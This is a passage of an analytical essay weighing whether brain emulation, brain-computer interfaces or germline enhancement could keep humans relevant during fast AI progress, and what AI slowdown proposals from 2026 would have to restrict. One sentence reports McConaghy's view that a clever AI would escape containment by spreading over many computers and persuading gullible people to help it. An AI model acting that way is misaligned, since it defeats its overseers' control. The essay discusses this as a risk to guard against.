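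Researchers haven't agreed on a test for a successful emulation. Matching recorded activity isn't enough, because quite different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar activity. Schons forecasts a good emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't be a copy of any one person.

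### Learning and other slow processes

Most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, an emulation like that might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Benson-Tilsen similarly objects that researchers have some understanding of what neurons do in under a second, but nobody knows much about the processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on.

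These processes are hard to study because researchers would have to watch the same synapses for hours or days, and the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then preserving each one at a chosen moment. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but these figures are rough and come from appendices that Claude mostly wrote. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need.

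Errors in the learning rules could be hard to spot. People can often think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue, but drugs that slightly change synaptic chemistry can alter mood or block new memories. An emulation with wrong learning rules might therefore seem normal in conversation but change over the following weeks as if it were permanently on a drug. According to the memo, a scan could easily produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

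### How much early advanced AI could help

Shulman would give this work to the first advanced AI, which could do the tracing, design experiments, and look for simpler models of neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulating a person would take about six months if everything worked the first time and developers spent about $10 billion. More than a year is likelier. Neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish, preparing the tissue takes several weeks, and researchers would want to emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain.

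Most of the remaining physical work can run in parallel. Technicians could cut a brain into 1.2 million blocks and image them on about 16,000 microscopes in a year, or on about 64,000 in three months. A year of follow-up on a patient with an implant can't be split up. An emulation running at five times human speed would also live through a year in about ten weeks, so developers could find slow-developing faults sooner than in a person with an implant. But the scan destroys the brain, so they couldn't compare the emulation's later behaviour with the original person's.

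If the estimate of about a year is right, emulation could arrive sooner than an interface. In the earlier examples, an interface took at least three years unless waiting made up only a tenth of the work. Schons doubts that AI would help so much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical processes.

Even a one-year wait for the first emulation would be long in a short takeoff. If AI improved 1,000-fold over two years at a constant growth rate, it would already be about 30 times as good as at the start when the emulation began running. The emulation would be an ordinary person who could think somewhat faster, so its developers would have to enhance it very quickly to keep up with AI.

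### What an emulation would cost to run

The first emulations would probably be slow and expensive compared with AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. The program would update the neurons every tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips would have to exchange results before the next update, which limits the emulation to about five times the speed of a living brain.

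An emulation running on 20,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, that is $8,000 for each hour of human thinking, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations.

Better software might cut these costs. A 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith put the computation needed to match the brain's cognitive work at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly 300 to 1,000 times less than the memo assumes for a detailed emulation. If engineers reduced both computation and memory by that factor, an hour of emulation would cost between about $40 and $130. They could then afford many more copies, some of which could join the software loop by improving the software that runs them.

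But AI developers would be improving their own systems at the same time, and they could make any change that helped. Engineers improving an emulation would have to keep whatever made it the same person, including parts of the brain that contribute little to research. The memo's author therefore expects emulations never to compete with AI built for a particular task. This seems likely for most work, so the case for emulation depends on whether people would trust a mind of human origin more than an AI.

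### Whether an enhanced copy would keep its values

An emulated person would start with human values, whereas AI developers have to train values into their systems. This is why Schons first became interested in emulation. He hoped it would make AI safer, but he is now less sure because AI is advancing so fast.

Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is more likely than other ways of enhancing people to produce a mind with distorted values. The brain regions beneath the cortex are especially important for what people care about, and their structure is more varied than the cortex's, so they would be harder to model accurately. Developers under pressure might release an emulation once it reasoned well, before they had modelled these regions properly. They would also fill gaps in the model by trial and error, and no normal childhood would shape the resulting mind.

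Enhancement adds to the risk, because if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, large changes to their intelligence could alter it more. Operators could inspect an emulation's internal state much more easily than a living brain's, but they might not be able to interpret it. Although researchers have spent years developing ways to test and inspect language models, they would have to start almost from scratch with emulations.

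### Whether brain research would help AI developers first

Bostrom shared Shulman's worry that partial knowledge of the brain would help AI developers first. In The Conversation, he expected emulation research to lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows ideas from the brain without copying it faithfully. He expected emulation to come later, starting with a crude version that produced a distorted, partly human mind. He thought neuromorphic AI would be a bad way to reach machine intelligence because its builders could succeed without properly understanding what they had built.

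Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to interfaces in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*. They suggest that AI researchers might learn from a half-understood version of the brain's formats before the biologists had finished their work. Benson-Tilsen adds that a partly successful emulation could itself be a major advance towards AGI, and a dangerous one, because no skull would limit its size.

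The size of this risk depends on how much AI still has to learn from the brain. If the cortex runs one simple learning algorithm that today's AI lacks, as *Foom & Doom 1* argues, finding it could start an extremely fast takeoff. If current methods are enough, the risk is much smaller. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. That estimate is an average, so there could still be a small chance of a very large effect.

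Some kinds of emulation research are probably riskier than others. AI developers would learn little about how to build a better learner from a map of one person's synapses, but they might learn a lot from the rules by which synapses change. Unfortunately, these rules are also the main thing emulation still lacks. Leaving emulation research to early AGI, as Shulman suggests, would stop it from hastening AGI, but the findings could still speed up the rest of takeoff.

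### What happens to the living person

The original question was whether people could keep up with AI by linking their brains to it. Emulation wouldn't make any living brain faster, and present scanning methods would kill the person being copied. If emulation worked, minds of human origin might stay relevant while everyone else fell as far behind AI as before. Living people might benefit if emulations of people they trusted checked AI systems' work. This would be the kind of temporary help Shulman had in mind, and it wouldn't make living people equal to AI.

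Some people would count the emulation as the same person, because it would have the same memories and character. Others would say the person had died and left a copy behind, especially if operators ran several copies at once. Experiments can't settle this, because every copy would remember being the original.

Gradual replacement is meant to avoid the sudden break that comes with scanning a brain and copying it into software. Surgeons or tiny machines would replace a living brain's neurons one by one with artificial ones that responded in the same way, while the person stayed awake and kept thinking. The person would end up with an artificial brain that engineers could speed up. If this preserved the person, the living human would become faster, so the method would fit the question about augmented humans much better than scanning does.

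Gradually replacing the brain's neurons with artificial ones would be much harder, though. Replacing all 86 billion in ten years means replacing about 270 every second. Each artificial neuron would have to connect to about 2,000 synapses on average without damaging the tissue around it, which today's electrodes can't do. Engineers would also need accurate models of how neurons learn, just as they would for emulation.

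Gradually replacing neurons with artificial ones would yield nearly all of its gain in speed at the end, because until then the artificial neurons would have to run at the same speed as the living ones they exchanged signals with. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a person's thinking time still depended on living neurons, the person could think at most ten times as fast as before. Gradual replacement would therefore probably arrive after emulation, and well after the years in which an ordinary person's judgement could still improve on AI's.

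## Slowing AI so that augmentation has time

If takeoff lasts only a year or two, brain interfaces and emulated brains would probably both arrive too late. People could try to slow AI's improvement, which would allow more time to build the interface and make merged humans' lead last longer afterwards. In the formula for the relevance window, ln M / (g_A − g_H), halving AI's growth rate doubles the window if merged humans aren't improving. Stopping AI's improvement completely would keep the window open for as long as the stop lasted.

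A slowdown would also delay augmentation. Suppose governments froze AI at a level where it made the thinking in a 15-year interface programme 3 times as fast instead of 10. The programme would then take 7 years instead of 4.2 if a fifth of the original time is waiting that AI can't shorten, and 10 years instead of 8.3 if half is. Merged humans would still be better off with the freeze, because the frozen AI wouldn't overtake them in the extra years.

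### What the time would be for

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI research and enhance people in the meantime. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, they call augmentation a wonderful field but "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D". The enhanced people would use the halt to look for a way out that nobody can see now, so an interface would only need to make them better researchers.

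In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen argues that few of the AI systems people could build would be good for humanity, and that developers have to get the first very powerful one right because a failure would kill everyone. He thinks trial and error won't work under those conditions, so people need better ideas, which require more brainpower. He also wants AI research paused, but thinks people would waste a pause unless they used it to work on a lasting solution.

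Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that anyone could stop AI for good. He argues that only a world government able to find every small group working on laptops and single graphics chips could prevent someone from eventually building a superintelligence. A superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than people, and no group of humans using tools by hand could match it. He therefore wants much closer cooperation between people and computers, starting with brain interfaces that cut the delay between them from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain would come later, and perhaps uploading minds into computers after that.

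Buterin's first step would not speed up the person's thinking. Against an AI a thousand times as fast, most of the benefit would have to come from the later steps, which would also take the longest to develop.

### Speeding up interfaces instead

In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy proposes "bci/acc", or accelerating brain-computer interfaces. In his slides, he rejects slowing AI with the phrase "no actual brakes". He also rejects locking AI up, because a clever enough system would spread itself over many computers and talk gullible people into helping it. Nor, in his view, would letting everyone build AI as fast as possible stop it from overtaking people. For him, the remaining option is to give humans what he calls a competitive substrate, meaning hardware for thought that can grow as AI's hardware does.

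He expects the market to fund this. People would start with devices that need no surgery, such as glasses that show subtitles and sensors that let the wearer send a message by thinking it. Buyers would then want better performance than these devices or existing medical implants provided. Western governments would allow implants for healthy people because of the risk from AI, or smaller countries would allow them first. Each generation of device would carry more data to a "co-brain" of chips with at least 100 times the brain's storage and computing power. Eventually the chips would do nearly all the thinking, and the biological part would drop out.

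Consumer demand could bring in money and volunteers, but it wouldn't shorten healing or follow-up. McConaghy acknowledges in his slides that the same market forces fund AI, and AI companies can sell improvements that don't require surgery. He gives no dates, so his plan doesn't show that interfaces would outpace AI.

McConaghy's end point is close to Shulman's prediction that merged humans would in effect become AI systems. He treats that as success because he thinks a device becomes part of its user, as a bicycle does for a practised rider.

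### Waiting for a generation of children

Benson-Tilsen prefers a slower method, germline enhancement, which changes or selects the genes a child is born with. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from other cells in the laboratory, then edit their DNA repeatedly or choose the chromosomes with the most favourable variants. Parents would then have the child through IVF.

His main argument for this over implants is that researchers can already compare the genes and abilities of living people, whereas nobody has comparable data on what makes an adult brain smarter. Each attempt on an adult might take a year and produce information about only one person. A developing brain also adapts to changes much more easily than an adult one.

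In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that a programme with $200 million to $1 billion could develop the method in 5 to 10 years. If the children began useful research at about 20, the first would be ready 25 to 30 years after the programme started. Another reader guessed about 50 years, because he expects regulators to wait until one lightly modified generation has reached adulthood safely before allowing larger changes in the next. He admitted he hadn't looked into it much.

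AI could help develop germline enhancement, but the enhanced children would still take 20 years to grow up. Germline enhancement is therefore useless in any takeoff that starts soon, unless governments stop AI for decades. Benson-Tilsen accepts that it would do almost nothing if advanced AI came within 15 years, but he thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will take longer.

To judge his case, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds such an AI. The chance that nobody has built one is 28% after 25 years and 21% after 30. Finishing in 25 years instead of 30 would therefore raise the chance of being in time by about 6 percentage points, which is a lot for a fairly cheap programme. If the yearly chance is 20%, the chance of being in time is under half a percent whether it takes 25 years or 30.

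### What AI companies have offered

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it.

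According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the statement called on the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, because such tools don't exist yet. It didn't call on any company to slow down immediately.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Augmentation was not one of his reasons for wanting more time.

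The governments' first response was discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake the United States.

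Later in September the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary White House accord encouraged companies to accept outside checks. Anthropic let in evaluators from METR. These measures make problems easier to notice, but none of them limits how fast AI improves.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for laws that would slow it down. One would slow self-improvement by making companies wait before using a new model to build its successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

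A waiting period matters most if the software loop becomes very fast. If a company could build each new model in a week, a 14-day wait would limit it to about 17 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to fewer than 4. But the total delay could still be short. If each model were four times as good as the last, a thousandfold improvement would take five generations, so 14-day waits would add at most ten weeks in all, and 90-day waits about 15 months. The longer waits would stretch a two-year takeoff to a little over three years.

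| Time augmentation would need | Time proposed or adopted |
|---|---|
| Interface programme, AI thinking 10 times as fast: 4.2 to 8.3 years | Anthropic's wait: 14 days per model |
| Interface programme, AI frozen at 3 times as fast: 7 to 10 years | Amodei's recommended wait: 60 to 90 days per model |
| Germline enhancement: 25 to 30 years | Anthropic's pretraining delay: at least 6 weeks |
| Germline enhancement over two generations: about 50 years | Amodei's aim in September: 1 to 2 years |

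An extra year or two would be enough only if the interface were already nearly finished and the takeoff itself were long enough for merged humans to keep a lead.

Competition explains much of the gap between the two columns. Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead within months, and the United States would lose its lead within a year. Slowing down for the 4 to 8 years an interface might need would therefore take an agreement that included China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, partly because catching up with the best models is easier than improving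 on them. But the lead would have to be several times larger than Amodei's estimate to change this conclusion.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Halving its current speed would only bring it back to the pace of 2025.

Two other proposals would suit augmentation better. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. If such a limit held, the gap between AI and merged humans would stop growing, and an interface that arrived late could still be useful. The limit would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than a person a machine is. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls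 for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. If every country obeyed the ban, even gene-edited children would have time to grow up.

### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

Augmentation could also use up some of the time that a slowdown provides. Bostrom argued in The Conversation in 2014 that enhancing people would "hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancement because he thought a more competent generation would manage the transition better, even if it came somewhat earlier.

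*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every version of the objection Benson-Tilsen could think of, including some he doesn't believe. The most important versions concern which kinds of work augmentation would speed up most. He distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Blue research depends heavily on brilliant people, so it would gain the most from having more of them. Persuading the public and negotiating laws depend more on patience and legwork, so regulation would fall behind.

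Alignment might also gain less than AI research from extra researchers. People who want to make AI more capable can run many experiments in parallel and combine the ideas that work. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run, because the worst problems may only appear in systems that nobody has built yet. Each of them also has to understand why earlier approaches failed before trying a new one, so a thousand extra researchers would duplicate much of one another's work.

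Benson-Tilsen's replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* vary in strength. One is a version of Bostrom's reversal test: if making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making them more intelligent probably would. The first premise is weak because less intelligent people would presumably take longer to build dangerous AI, which is the reverse of Bostrom's objection.

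He also argues that millions of geniuses could cure diseases and create abundance themselves, which would weaken the case for building advanced AI. This argument might persuade the public, but a company would still profit from having AI that its rivals lacked.

Another reply is that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more clearly and stop, but the events of 2026 only partly support this. Many of the people who signed the July statement clearly see a danger, but they work for the companies building the technology, and competition gives each company a reason to continue. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* raised a similar doubt, arguing that even if the reader's own IQ were 145, millions of people would be smarter, and almost none of them are working on the risk. If intelligence does so little to improve people's choice of problems, more of it might speed up research without improving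 judgement. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but expected enhancement to remain valuable alongside efforts to improve other traits, for example through good parenting.

How much enhanced people would speed up AI depends on who is doing AI research when they arrive. A company that runs tens of thousands of AI researchers at 30 times human speed would gain little from a few hundred cleverer employees. If people are still doing the research 25 years from now, a generation of geniuses could speed it up a great deal. The objection is therefore strongest against germline enhancement, which matters only if advanced AI is decades away, and weakest against an interface that arrives during takeoff.

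### What a slowdown would have to restrict

Limiting chips looks like the easiest way to slow AI, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply and heat. But a limit on chips alone would not stop AI from improving its own software.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add another threefold, for a combined twelvefold improvement in AI each year. If dangerous AI is five years away at that rate, reaching it requires a gain of about 250,000-fold. The table shows how long that gain would take under different restrictions.

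| Chips | Pace of software research | Time to the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Growing fourfold a year | Normal | 5 years |
| Frozen | Normal | 11 years |
| Growing fourfold a year | 8 times normal | 15 months |
| Frozen | 8 times normal | 17 months |
| Frozen | 2 times normal | 5.7 years |

While people do the research, freezing chips gives augmentation about six years, enough for an interface programme in the more favourable cases. Once AI speeds up software research eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's median, the same freeze gives about two months, or somewhat more in practice because researchers would have less compute for experiments. To regain more than five years, governments would have to freeze chips and limit AI's speed-up of research to about twofold.

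The rules would therefore have to cover how companies use AI inside their own labs. Amodei's waiting period is a mild rule of this kind, but Anthropic's delay to pretraining is not, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, as UA.News points out. The company can save up better methods for the big run, which will make up for part of the delay.

A slowdown meant to help augmentation would also need an exception for augmentation research, since brain-computer interface companies want AI to speed up their work. That exception would be hard to define, because an AI that improves Neuralink's decoders is doing machine-learning research, and some of the methods it finds might work in other AI systems. An inspector would have to look at what each AI was working on and where the results went.

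Embedded evaluators could do that job if companies gave them enough access. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A rule about software research depends on this access far more than a limit on data centres does, because outsiders cannot see a company's algorithms.

Research outside the big companies would be even harder to control. People can do Blue research on ordinary computers and in conversation, and Benson-Tilsen thinks regulators would struggle even to define it. How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Small groups probably couldn't overtake the leading companies in a year or two, but over the 25 years it would take to raise a generation of gene-edited children, they would have better ideas to build on and much faster computers.
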